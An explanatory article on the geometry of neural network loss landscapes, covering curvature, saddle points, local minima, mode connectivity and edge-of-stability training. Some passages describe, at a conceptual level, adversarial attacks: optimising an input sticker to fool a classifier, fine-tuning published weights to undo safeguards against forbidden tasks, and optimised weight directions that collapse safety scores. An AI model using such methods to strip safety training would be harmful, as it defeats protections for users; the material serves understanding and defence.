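# High-dimensional loss landscapes: what gradient geometry tells us about training, fine-tuning and attacks

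## What is a loss landscape, and why do pictures of it mislead?

A loss landscape is a way of picturing how wrong a neural network is under every setting of the numbers that somebody is free to change. The network is a function that takes an input, such as an image or text, and computes an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers, determine which function it is. Small image classifiers have under a million weights, and large language models have billions. The loss is a single number for how bad the outputs are, usually the average error over a set of examples.

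If a network had only two weights, we could draw its loss landscape as a map, with the weights as coordinates and the loss as altitude. We can't draw the landscape for a billion weights, but the definition still holds, and researchers still talk about valleys, slopes and ridges. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the loss to energy in a physical system and training to a search for low-energy states. Fine-tuning a network and attacking one are similar searches, and their success depends on the shape of the surface. But most people's intuitions about shape come from three dimensions, and some of them are badly wrong in a billion dimensions.

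### Gradient, step and curvature

A function of one variable has one slope at each point, its derivative. A function of n variables has n slopes, and the gradient is the vector that lists them. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so its negative is the direction of steepest local descent. Gradient descent repeats a single move:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Take a single weight w with loss w², whose slope is 2w. At w = 3 the slope is 6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, closer to the minimum at zero. A learning rate of 1.1 moves it to 3 − 6.6 = −3.6, past the minimum to a point where the loss is higher than at the start. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples rather than the whole dataset. Computing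 all n slopes takes only a few times as much computation as computing the loss once. Training a network with billions of weights would be infeasible otherwise.

The gradient treats the ground as a tilted plane. To describe how the ground bends one needs second derivatives, and the Hessian is the matrix of all of them: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in variable i changes as variable j moves. Every Hessian of a smooth loss has n mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, that serve as natural axes for the bending. Each has a number, its eigenvalue, which is the curvature along it. At a point where the gradient is zero, a small step with components Δ₁, …, Δₙ along these axes changes the loss by roughly

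½ (λ₁Δ₁² + λ₂Δ₂² + … + λₙΔₙ²)

where the λs are the eigenvalues. The loss rises along axes with positive λ and falls along axes with negative λ. If every λ is positive, the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, like a mountain pass, which is the lowest point of the ridge and the highest point of the road over it. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. In trained networks, Huang and Deng report, a few eigenvalues are large and the great bulk lie close to zero, so the surface bends strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in most of the others.

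### Two landscapes

In training, the weights vary and the data stay fixed. Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) during a long run on a large, general body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the weights where pretraining stopped and trains the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset or reward, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Both stages move through the same space of weights, but their losses differ, so a point that is low in one landscape can be high in the other.

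An attack usually works on a different landscape, where the attacker keeps the weights fixed and varies the input. Even a tiny colour photograph, 32 pixels by 32, has 3,072 variables, because each pixel has three colour values. The height is whatever number the attacker wants to change, such as the classifier's error on that photograph.

In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini reduces nearly all attacks of this kind to two choices. The attacker picks an objective, which is a number to raise or lower, and an optimiser, which is the procedure for changing it. He sets aside attacks in which someone types prompts to persuade the model as they would a person. One of his examples is a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. The objective measures how wrong the classifier is, and the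 optimiser is gradient descent on the sticker's appearance. Carlini recommends a simple objective because it achieves most of what the attacker wants and makes it easier to see what is going wrong, though a mathematically purer one may do slightly better.

The same two choices describe attacks on weights. Some developers have tried to build models that can't be fine-tuned for dangerous tasks even after their weights are published. An attacker who has those weights picks an objective (performance on the forbidden task) and runs an optimiser over the weights. Whether an attack uses the input landscape or the weight landscape therefore depends on what the attacker can change.

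Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, argue that the loss landscape over a model's weights is directly linked to the one over its inputs. A language model's first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix of embedding weights, W. If those weights change by δW, the next layer receives Wx + δW·x. If W can produce every possible vector, as they assume it can in current models, then some change to the input, δx, has the same effect, because W·δx can equal δW·x. Any damaging change to the first layer's weights can therefore be matched by a change to the input. However, that input change may be large, and it may not correspond to any actual text, since text comes in whole tokens. The argument is thus a fairly loose reason to expect fragility to weight changes and fragility to input changes to go together.

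### What a billion dimensions do to directions and distances

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in n dimensions, its size is typically about 1/√n. We can choose the first axis to lie along one of them, so that the cosine is the other's component along that axis. The other direction is a vector of length 1, so its n squared components add up to 1. Because it is random, each squared component averages 1/n, which gives the cosine a typical size of 1/√n. That is about 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.00003 in a billion. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) gives the average size as √(2/(πn)), which is about a fifth smaller and shrinks at the same rate.

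The slope of the loss in any direction equals the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between that direction and the gradient. In a billion dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so a short random step changes the loss about 30,000 times less than an equally short step along the gradient, and half the time it moves the loss the wrong way. Someone who tries a few thousand random steps and sees no change has learned how the loss behaves in most directions, but almost nothing about the best or worst direction.

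Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball also lies close to its surface. Shrinking the radius by 1% leaves 0.99ⁿ of the volume in n dimensions, which is 97% in three dimensions and about 0.004% in a thousand. If an experimenter samples weight changes uniformly up to some maximum size, practically every sample is close to that maximum, and small changes almost never come up. Random noise also has a nearly fixed size. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of 7 billion weights moves the model a distance of about 837, give or take about 0.01.

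### Why a random slice looks like a valley

Researchers can't plot a billion dimensions, so they plot slices. They pick a point in weight space, usually the end of a training run, and two random directions from it, then plot the loss over the plane those directions define.

By the formula above, the curvature of such a slice is λ₁u₁² + … + λₙuₙ² along a direction of length 1 with components u₁, …, uₙ on the Hessian's axes. For a random direction, each u² averages 1/n, so the expected curvature is the average eigenvalue. When n is large and no small group of eigenvalues dominates, the curvature varies little from one random direction to the next.

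Suppose a saddle point in one million dimensions has 1,000 eigenvalues of −1 and 999,000 eigenvalues of +0.01. The average curvature is (−1,000 + 9,990) / 1,000,000, or about +0.009. The standard deviation across random directions is about 0.000045, so zero curvature is about 200 standard deviations below the average, and practically every random slice would look like a valley. Yet 1,000 perpendicular directions lead down from this point, and the surface bends a hundred times as strongly along each of them as along any of the upward ones. Random slices don't show these downward directions because a random direction has only about a thousandth of its squared length in them.

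In *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) show that, in general, the expected curvature in a random slice is proportional to the mean curvature of the full surface. A saddle will therefore appear on average as a minimum, a maximum or a flat patch, depending on whether that mean is positive, negative or zero. They then built artificial saddles in which one curvature was zero and the rest were +1 or −1, cut 10,000 random planes through each, and counted how many showed a saddle.

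| Directions curving up | Directions curving down | Random planes that look like a saddle |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | about 70% |
| 1,000 | 800 | about 0.5% |
| 800 | 200 | practically none |

A random slice of the loss landscape has a fair chance of showing a downward direction if upward and downward directions are equally common. But with even a modest majority of upward directions, 199 in 200 slices show no descent, although 800 directions lead downward.

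Real networks behave in the same way. Böttcher and Wheeler studied two image classifiers that Li and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The smaller, ResNet-56, has 855,770 weights, so its Hessian has more than 700 billion entries. Böttcher and Wheeler found its largest and smallest eigenvalues, 5,007.9 and −16.4, without writing out the matrix. They repeatedly multiplied the Hessian by vectors, and each product takes only two rounds of differentiation. The loss looked like a bowl on random planes through the trained network, but like a saddle on the plane along the eigenvectors for those two eigenvalues.

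The second network, DenseNet-121, has about seven million weights and extreme eigenvalues of 1,937.5 and −109.1. A step of about 0.2 along the hidden direction, which the random slices had missed, cut the training loss more than tenfold, even though the network already classified every training image correctly. But the loss on held-out test images was relatively large at that point, so taking the step would not obviously have produced a better classifier.

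Many random slices can agree and still mislead, as the saddle in a million dimensions shows. Olarte Rodríguez and Bäck (2026), in *Does Dimensionality Reduction via Random Projections Preserve Landscape Features?*, found something similar for optimisation problems in general. When they computed standard numerical descriptions of a landscape after randomly projecting it to fewer dimensions, the values often no longer represented the original problem. Some values that looked stable under projection may have reflected the projection more than the landscape.

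### What the famous surface plots show

The best-known pictures of loss landscapes come from Li and colleagues, who drew one network's surface as a smooth bowl and another's as a jagged mountain range. A good part of their work deals with how the scale of the weights can make such plots misleading. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change the function. But a step of fixed length is now smaller relative to the first layer's weights and larger relative to the second's, so the same function can look flat or sharp.

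"Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" compares two training runs of one classifier, one with small batches of examples and one with large batches. Along the line between the two solutions, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. With weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, the large-batch solution looked wider, although the small-batch network still did better on new images. The apparent widths mostly reflected the size of the weights. The paper's remedy, filter normalisation, rescales each random direction used for plotting so that its component for each filter (the group of weights that feeds one unit) has the same length as the filter itself.

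With that correction, they compared architectures. A 20-layer network had a gentle surface, but at 56 and 110 layers the surface became chaotic, with large regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the minimum. Adding skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, removed the chaos, and the contours around the minimum had almost the same width and shape at 20 layers and at 110. This matches their training results, as they could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections.

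The jaggedness in these plots is real, because a slice is part of the surface. Smoothness is much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a bowl-shaped slice means only that positive curvature dominates on average. They therefore computed the smallest and largest eigenvalues across each plot. In the smooth-looking DenseNet plot, the most negative eigenvalue stayed below 1% of the largest positive one in magnitude over a large region. This check would have exposed the million-dimensional saddle. But Böttcher and Wheeler's figures for DenseNet-121 at the trained point give a ratio of nearly 6%, and a ratio of two extremes doesn't show how many directions curve downward.

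Random planes also show the path of training poorly. When Li and colleagues projected a training run onto two random directions, almost none of the movement was visible, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the path. The two directions that best fit the path captured between 40% and 90% of its variation. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) uses Hessian eigenvectors instead of random directions, because its analysis of scale invariance suggests that random projections may reveal little about how gradient descent moves.

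### Existing, near and findable

Language models show an equally large gap between typical and extreme directions. Chen and colleagues took three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, moved each one in a straight line through weight space, and re-ran benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety along the way. In a random direction, the scores barely changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed. In a direction found by optimisation, with steps of matching length, every score collapsed almost immediately. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of all directions left the safety score intact under noise of 0.01 per weight. This is compatible with the collapse in the optimised direction, because the result covers most directions but not all of them.

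Defences against attacks often go wrong because, as Carlini told Cognitive Revolution, many are "predicated on the belief that things are working in 3 dimensions". A designer perturbs an image at random, sees that the label doesn't change, and infers that errors must be far away. But in thousands of dimensions, he said, a random walk may go a very long way without meeting an error, even when a short step in the right direction would reach one.

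Whether a good point exists, whether it is near, and whether a search can find it are separate questions. A good point is a setting of the variables with the low loss that the searcher wants, so for an attacker it is an input that makes the model fail. It is near if it lies within a given distance of where the search starts, and findable if a search from there will reach it with the available compute. A theorem that a network can represent some function establishes only that a good point exists. Being near doesn't make a point findable, since the downward directions of the million-dimensional saddle begin right where the search starts and random sampling will still never find them. Training from random weights, however, regularly finds solutions that are far from its starting point. When a search fails, there may be no good point, it may be too far away, or the optimiser may have been the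 wrong one.

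## Does training get stuck in bad local minima?

At a local minimum every small step increases the loss, so gradient descent stops there even if much better weights exist elsewhere. For years many researchers expected this to be the main obstacle to training neural networks. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, recall that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s trained unreliably. This pushed part of the field towards methods with convex losses, which have no bad minima. Concern about local minima later motivated techniques such as unsupervised pretraining, as Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe note in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014).

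Larger networks mostly don't get stuck in bad local minima. Training runs that start from different random weights end at different weights, but they usually perform about equally well. Practitioners have seen this so often that few dispute it. The explanations are much less certain, because the theorems mostly concern random functions or very small networks.

### Counting the ways down

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. For it to be a local minimum, all n eigenvalues of the Hessian have to be positive. If each eigenvalue were independently as likely to be positive as negative, a critical point would be a minimum with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is a quarter for two variables and about 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred. In a network with a million weights, practically every critical point would be a saddle with about half a million directions leading down. By this argument, extra weights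 make training easier because each one adds another possible direction in which the loss decreases.

The signs of a matrix's eigenvalues aren't independent like coin tosses, though. In a large symmetric matrix with random Gaussian entries, the probability density of the eigenvalues contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair, so it falls to zero when two of them coincide. Physicists picture the eigenvalues as charges on a line that repel one another while a spring pulls each towards zero. The charges settle into a symmetric spread with a semicircular density, half of them on each side of zero. Squeezing them all onto the positive side takes energy that grows with the number of pairs, which is about N²/2 for N eigenvalues. Dean and Majumdar (2006), in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated that the probability of all the eigenvalues being positive falls roughly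 as exp(−0.275 N²). For N = 100 that is around 10⁻¹¹⁹³, so minima look far rarer than under the coin toss.

But this figure doesn't carry over to critical points of a random surface. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied smooth random functions whose values follow a bell curve. The Hessian at a critical point has the same semicircle of eigenvalues, but here the whole semicircle can shift towards positive values, which is much more likely than the charges being squeezed together. Their formulas imply that about e⁻ᴺ of all critical points are minima, a smaller fraction than 2⁻ᴺ but far larger than the exp(−0.275 N²) for an unconstrained random matrix.

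The height of the minima matters more than their number. In Bray and Dean's calculation, the lower a critical point is, the further its semicircle of Hessian eigenvalues typically sits towards positive values. Below a certain critical height, the whole semicircle is positive and nearly all critical points are minima. A tenth of the way from there up to the average height of the surface, about 1.9% of directions lead down, or 19,000 directions in a million dimensions. At the average height, half of them do. Minima exist far above the critical height, but saddles outnumber them exponentially. A search on such a surface could get stuck in a minimum, but it would nearly always be a low one.

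Even for random functions, critical points sort into layers by height and number of downward directions only in some settings. Azaïs and Delmas (2025) proved in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* that there are three regimes, depending on how fast the volume of the region grows with its dimension, and that the layers appear in only one of them.

### Are neural networks like random functions?

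A network's architecture and data give its loss a great deal of structure, so somebody has to show that the argument about randomly drawn functions applies to it.

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the connection. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each active path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it. They turned this sum into the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physics model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins, whose landscape mathematicians had already worked out. The derivation required strong assumptions. They assumed that every path is equally likely to be active, whatever the input, and that the inputs on different paths are independent, although in a real network the same pixel feeds an enormous number of paths. They also assumed that many weights are redundant, that the remaining ones are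 spread evenly over the network, and that the sum of their squares is fixed.

Under these assumptions, the lowest critical points of a very large network form layers. The bottom layer contains only minima, the next also has saddles with one downward direction, and so on up to a threshold. Above that threshold, almost all critical points are saddles with a great many downward directions. Choromanska and colleagues describe the assumptions as possibly unrealistic. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues call them "very strong" in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), where they extend the calculation beyond ReLU activations and find both strengths and weaknesses in the spin-glass approach.

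Choromanska and colleagues trained networks with 25 to 500 hidden units on small images of handwritten digits, from 1,000 random starts. Small networks sometimes ended with poor solutions, but as the networks grew, the final test losses bunched together, even after rescaling. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell, from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500, so finding the very lowest training loss became less useful. These results agree with the spin-glass model, but any theory without bad minima would also predict the bunching, so it is weak evidence for that model in particular.

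Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues tested this more directly in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). In small networks trained on shrunken images, they searched for critical points with Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to move toward points where the gradient is zero, whether minima or saddles. For the digit images, half of the searches began near points that training had passed through and half at random weights. The critical points with higher error had a larger share of negative eigenvalues, much as Bray and Dean's calculation predicts. However, the eigenvalues didn't follow a semicircle, and a large cluster of them was at zero.

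That cluster is a problem for the measurement itself. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that such searches can stop where the gradient isn't zero. One of their examples, reduced to a single variable, is the function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x. Its slope, x³ − 6x + 9, is zero only at x = −3. But near x = 1.41 the slope falls to about 3.3 and then rises again, so a search that tries to shrink the slope can settle there. In many dimensions, the same thing happens wherever the Hessian multiplied by the gradient gives zero. Frye and colleagues call such places gradient-flat, because the loss has no curvature along the gradient. These places are common because networks have many Hessian eigenvalues near zero.

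Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches for critical points on a small network. Only 14 ended at likely critical points, while 28 ended in gradient-flat regions and the other 58 in neither. Plotting loss against the share of negative eigenvalues at the flattest points of each search gave a curve very like the one Dauphin and colleagues had reported, although most of these points weren't critical points. The few likely critical points showed a different pattern. So the best-known measurement in favour of the counting argument may not have been taken at critical points. This weakens the evidence for the argument but doesn't show that it is wrong about networks. In another network, which had enough weights to fit 50 randomly labelled images, Frye and colleagues found a bad local minimum.

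### Bad minima that training does find

The clearest counterexamples come from a simple setting in which one network, the teacher, generates the correct answers and a second network, the student, is trained to reproduce them. Each network sums the outputs of a single layer of ReLU units. If the student has as many units as the teacher, it can match the teacher exactly and reach zero loss, so any local minimum with a higher loss is called "spurious".

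Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that spurious minima exist for every width from 6 to 20 units. They ran gradient descent until it nearly stopped, then verified by computer, with guaranteed precision, that the gradient was tiny, the loss curved upward in every direction, and the curvature couldn't change fast enough nearby to undo this. The loss is therefore higher everywhere on the surface of a small ball around the point than at its centre, so the ball must contain a local minimum. The loss at the point was also too high for that minimum to be the global one.

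Training got stuck in these minima more often as the number of dimensions grew, which is the opposite of what the coin-toss argument suggests. When the student had 6 units (36 weights), 0.3% of runs ended in one, compared with 94% when it had 20 units (400 weights). The average loss at these minima also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033.

When the student had at least two more units than it needed, Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima in any run, up to the 20 units they tried. One spare unit helped less, and 49% of runs with a 19-unit teacher still got trapped.

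Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) described the traps in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. In a successful run, each student unit lines up with one teacher unit. In a trapped run, one or more student units point away from their teacher units, and the others shift slightly to compensate for the error. This compensation cancels the gradient, so training does not turn the misdirected units round. The loss depends mostly on how many units are misdirected, so runs end at a few distinct loss levels. For a teacher with 17 units, 10,000 runs at each student width ended as follows.

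| Misdirected units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

The rest of the runs ended in other states. In a second comparison in the same paper, ordinary gradient descent succeeded only 77.5% of the time with 19 units. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both comparisons show that spare units help a lot.

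A spare unit helps because it adds a direction in which the loss can fall. Huang and colleagues placed a wider student at one of the old traps, with the extra unit switched off, and nudged all the weights slightly. Without a spare unit the student had settled back, but now it moved away, because the trap had become a saddle. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that this happens for several infinite families of symmetric minima, and that adding two units removes all of those families without creating new spurious minima. With one spare unit, Huang and colleagues find that the simplest traps disappear but more complicated ones remain, some of which exist only in the wider network. Showing that every old trap has an exit therefore doesn't rule out traps in the wider network.

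The number of units the student has beyond what the task needs seems to matter here, rather than the number of dimensions as such. For a real task nobody knows how many units are needed, so the result gives no threshold for practical networks. The result also depends on leaving the spare units unconstrained. When Huang and colleagues forced every unit's weight vector to keep a fixed length, students with two spare units couldn't reach zero loss, because the spare units couldn't shrink to zero. When they also forced the vectors to stay perpendicular to one another, a 17-unit student never found the solution, though a two-unit student did.

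### Saddle points cost time

A search that ends up near a saddle instead of a minimum can still descend, but finding the way down may take a while. Along an axis with eigenvalue λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1 − learning rate × λ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an eigenvalue of −0.1, the distance grows by 1% per step. A search that starts 10⁻¹⁰ away along that axis needs about 2,300 steps to reach a distance of 1. The loss hardly changes for most of that time, so the training curve would look as if the search had reached a minimum.

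Dauphin and colleagues found such a case in a network with seven hidden layers. Ordinary training stalled at an error of 1.0. They then switched to a method that divides each component of the step by the absolute value of the curvature along that axis, so it takes long steps where the surface bends gently. The error fell to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69 on that benchmark, so there was still a way down from where ordinary training had stalled.

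Theoretical results on how long such delays can last are mixed. Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent from a random start almost always escapes saddles eventually. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017), Du, Lee and colleagues showed that escape can take exponentially many steps, even for fairly natural starting points and functions that aren't pathological. But in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017), Jin, Ge and colleagues proved that if gradient descent occasionally gets a small random push, the number of steps it needs grows only with a power of the logarithm of the dimension. The logarithm of a billion is 1.5 times that of a million, so size alone adds little. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the guarantee to stochastic gradients, again with added perturbations.

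These guarantees rule out getting stuck at saddles that curve clearly downward in at least one direction. They don't ensure that training reaches a good minimum, and they mostly don't cover saddles where the lowest curvature is zero. Frye and colleagues' measurements suggest that networks may have some saddles of this kind.

### Paths from start to solution, and between solutions

Goodfellow and colleagues instead looked for obstacles after training had finished, by measuring the loss along a straight line from a network's random starting weights to its final weights. They found no significant obstacle for a variety of networks that were state of the art in 2014. If training had had to avoid many bad minima, one would expect the loss to rise at least somewhere along that line.

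The result hasn't held up well at larger scale. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirms it for handwritten digits, but on larger, more modern tasks the loss stays high along the line until close to the solution. If the line begins a little later in training, a barrier appears on it. Such a barrier removes the evidence that the landscape is simple, but it doesn't mean that training was ever stuck, since gradient descent can go around it.

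When a network is trained twice from different random weights, a path of low loss generally connects the two solutions, so they are not in separate valleys, even though the loss usually rises steeply on the straight line between them. This is called mode connectivity, a mode being one of the solutions. Two groups found it in 2018. Garipov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, fixed the two solutions as endpoints and trained the curve between them to have a low average loss. A path with a single bend was enough to keep the loss low throughout. Draxler and colleagues reached a similar result in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method that chemists developed for finding routes between arrangements of atoms. Fort and Jastrzebski (2019) then found low-loss surfaces that join more than two solutions at once.

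So for these image classifiers, the solutions looked like separate pits with high walls because researchers had looked only along the straight lines between them. An optimiser had to search for the low-loss curves, however, and a random path between the same endpoints would pass through regions of high loss. The curves also join solutions that training had already reached, so they don't show whether bad minima exist where training doesn't go.

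Extra width is one explanation for the connections. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves a network's function unchanged, so a layer of 20 units has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ equivalent arrangements of every solution. A spare unit whose output weight is zero allows moves between arrangements without changing the loss. One copies a working unit's input weights into the spare, then gradually shifts the output weight across, which frees the original unit to take the next one's place. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) analyses how such symmetries and inactive units help connect solutions of two-layer networks trained with a penalty on large weights. For deep networks, the main evidence that solutions are connected is still the curves that people have found between them.

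## What path does gradient descent take?

Training looks like a ball bouncing between the walls of a valley while drifting slowly along the floor. Step size affects both how fast it drifts and which valleys it can enter. Both effects arise because the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others.

### A few steep directions and a great many flat ones

Like Huang and Deng, Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes trained networks as having a large bulk of Hessian eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports that the eight leading eigenvalues of one ten-class classifier run from 828.6 down to 20.5, while the median eigenvalue in the bulk is 0.0134. The loss therefore curves about 62,000 times as strongly in the most sharply curved direction as in a typical one.

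The outliers have several possible explanations, which could all be partly right. Papyan argues that a classifier has roughly one outlier per class because examples of the same class pull the weights in similar directions. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) instead traces a similar split to the number of layers. In an idealised network with L layers and no activation functions, the largest eigenvalues are about L times the size of the next group, and the rest are zero. Arjevani argues that real networks are close to a more symmetric set-up in which many eigenvalues are exactly equal or exactly zero, and that departures from this symmetry spread the eigenvalues into clusters and outliers.

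Hessian-vector products, which Böttcher and Wheeler used to find the two extreme eigenvalues, can also show how the rest are distributed. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) uses them to estimate a slightly blurred histogram of the eigenvalues for networks with more than ten million weights. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) applied this method to language models with up to 100 billion weights. They compute the gradient at two points on either side of the model's weights and subtract, so each product takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradients.

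### When a step is too long

Suppose the loss depends on one weight x and equals ½Sx², so that its curvature is S everywhere and its slope is Sx. One step of gradient descent gives

new x = x − learning rate × Sx = (1 − learning rate × S) × x

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 100, the factor is zero and a single step lands on the minimum. At a curvature of 150 the factor is −0.5, so x jumps to the other side of the minimum but ends up closer to it. At 200 the factor is −1, and x alternates between two points forever. At 210 it is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start. The steps grow once the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate.

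In many dimensions, a quadratic loss behaves like this separately along each of the Hessian's axes, so the sharpness limits the learning rate for all of them. This makes progress slow along directions with much lower curvature. For the classifier with a sharpness of 828.6, the highest stable learning rate would be about 0.0024. At that rate, halving the distance to the minimum along a typical bulk direction would take about 21,000 steps.

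### The edge of stability

Textbooks advise keeping the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness, which guarantees that the loss on a quadratic falls at every step. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that training rarely meets this condition. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient on all the training examples at each step, to exclude the effects of random batches.

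One network that Cohen and colleagues trained had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing along the steepest direction, further each time, as on the quadratic. After about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. On a quadratic they would have kept growing, but here they stopped. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run, though it often rose from one step to the next. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and found it across a range of architectures and tasks.

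The learning rate limits the sharpness. Cutting the rate in the middle of a run, from 2/200 to 2/300, made the sharpness immediately start rising again until it reached the new threshold. With steps too small for the threshold to matter, the sharpness of one standard image network rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping that network stable throughout would require a learning rate below 0.0009. Training at a stable rate can be slow. In one comparison, a rate low enough to stay stable needed 3,700 steps, while a higher one needed 1,000.

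Classical theory predicts the start of the swings but not the recovery. It also doesn't explain why the sharpness rises, and neither do Cohen and colleagues. The rise is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that the sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would settle. With random batches, the sharpness depends on the learning rate and the batch size but doesn't settle at 2 divided by the learning rate.

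### Why the swings don't blow up

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the curvature of a network's loss changes from place to place. Take a loss of ½yx², where y is a second weight. The curvature in the x direction is y, and the slope in the y direction is ½x². As x swings from side to side its sign alternates, but x² is always positive, so every step lowers y. The wider the swings, the faster the valley flattens, and once y drops below the threshold the swings shrink. (Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built a simple function of their own that behaves like this and ends with its sharpness just under the threshold.)

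The same thing happens in a network. If the weights are displaced by x along the steepest direction u, where the sharpness is S, then

gradient there ≈ gradient at the centre + x·S·u + ½x²·(gradient of S)

The middle term causes the swings and averages to zero. The last term has a nonzero average, which pushes the weights towards lower sharpness.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, use this to predict the smoothed path of training without following every swing. Their central flow moves the weights steadily along

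−learning rate × [gradient of the loss + ½σ² × gradient of S]

where σ² is the average of x². Only one value of σ² exactly cancels the natural rise in sharpness and holds S at 2 divided by the learning rate, so they use that one. When several directions are at the threshold, a matrix replaces σ². Geometrically, the flow takes the downhill direction, removes whatever part of it would increase the sharpness beyond the threshold, and follows the rest. The loss along this smoothed path never rises. The measured loss is higher by about σ² divided by the learning rate, because the real weights are up on the walls and the averaged ones are near the floor.

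For a small vision transformer, the weights predicted by the flow stayed close to the actual ones, and the flow also predicted the size of the swings. An approximation that ignored the swings drifted away from the actual weights once training reached the edge of stability. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, since the flow quantitatively predicts a path through weight space. But the flow takes the threshold from observation, and its derivation is informal. The flow covers only full-batch training and becomes less accurate at large learning rates or when the loss spikes.

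In the central flow, the learning rate sets both the speed of training and an upper limit on sharpness. Doubling the learning rate doubles the speed but halves the limit, so training can no longer enter regions where the sharpness is more than half the old limit.

Most language models are trained with some version of Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size, based on the recent size of its gradients. Cohen and colleagues analysed RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum (a running average of past steps). For RMSProp, the ceiling applies to the curvature after rescaling by the step sizes. Wide swings lower this rescaled curvature by pushing the weights towards flatter regions and by enlarging the gradients, which shortens the steps.

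### Sharpness in language-model pretraining

Results from small image classifiers may not carry over to large language models, and the evidence on language models is recent. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined models of up to 787 million weights. At a given point in training, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, removed the effect of negative curvature, and simulated further training at various learning rates. In one example the approximation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the model was close to the edge of stability, although real training at the higher rate was fine. Being this close to the edge was common but not universal, and it stopped happening when the learning rate or the batch size was small enough.

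They also found negative curvature throughout pretraining, although it was smaller in magnitude than the largest positive curvature. These models therefore kept improving without settling into a local minimum.

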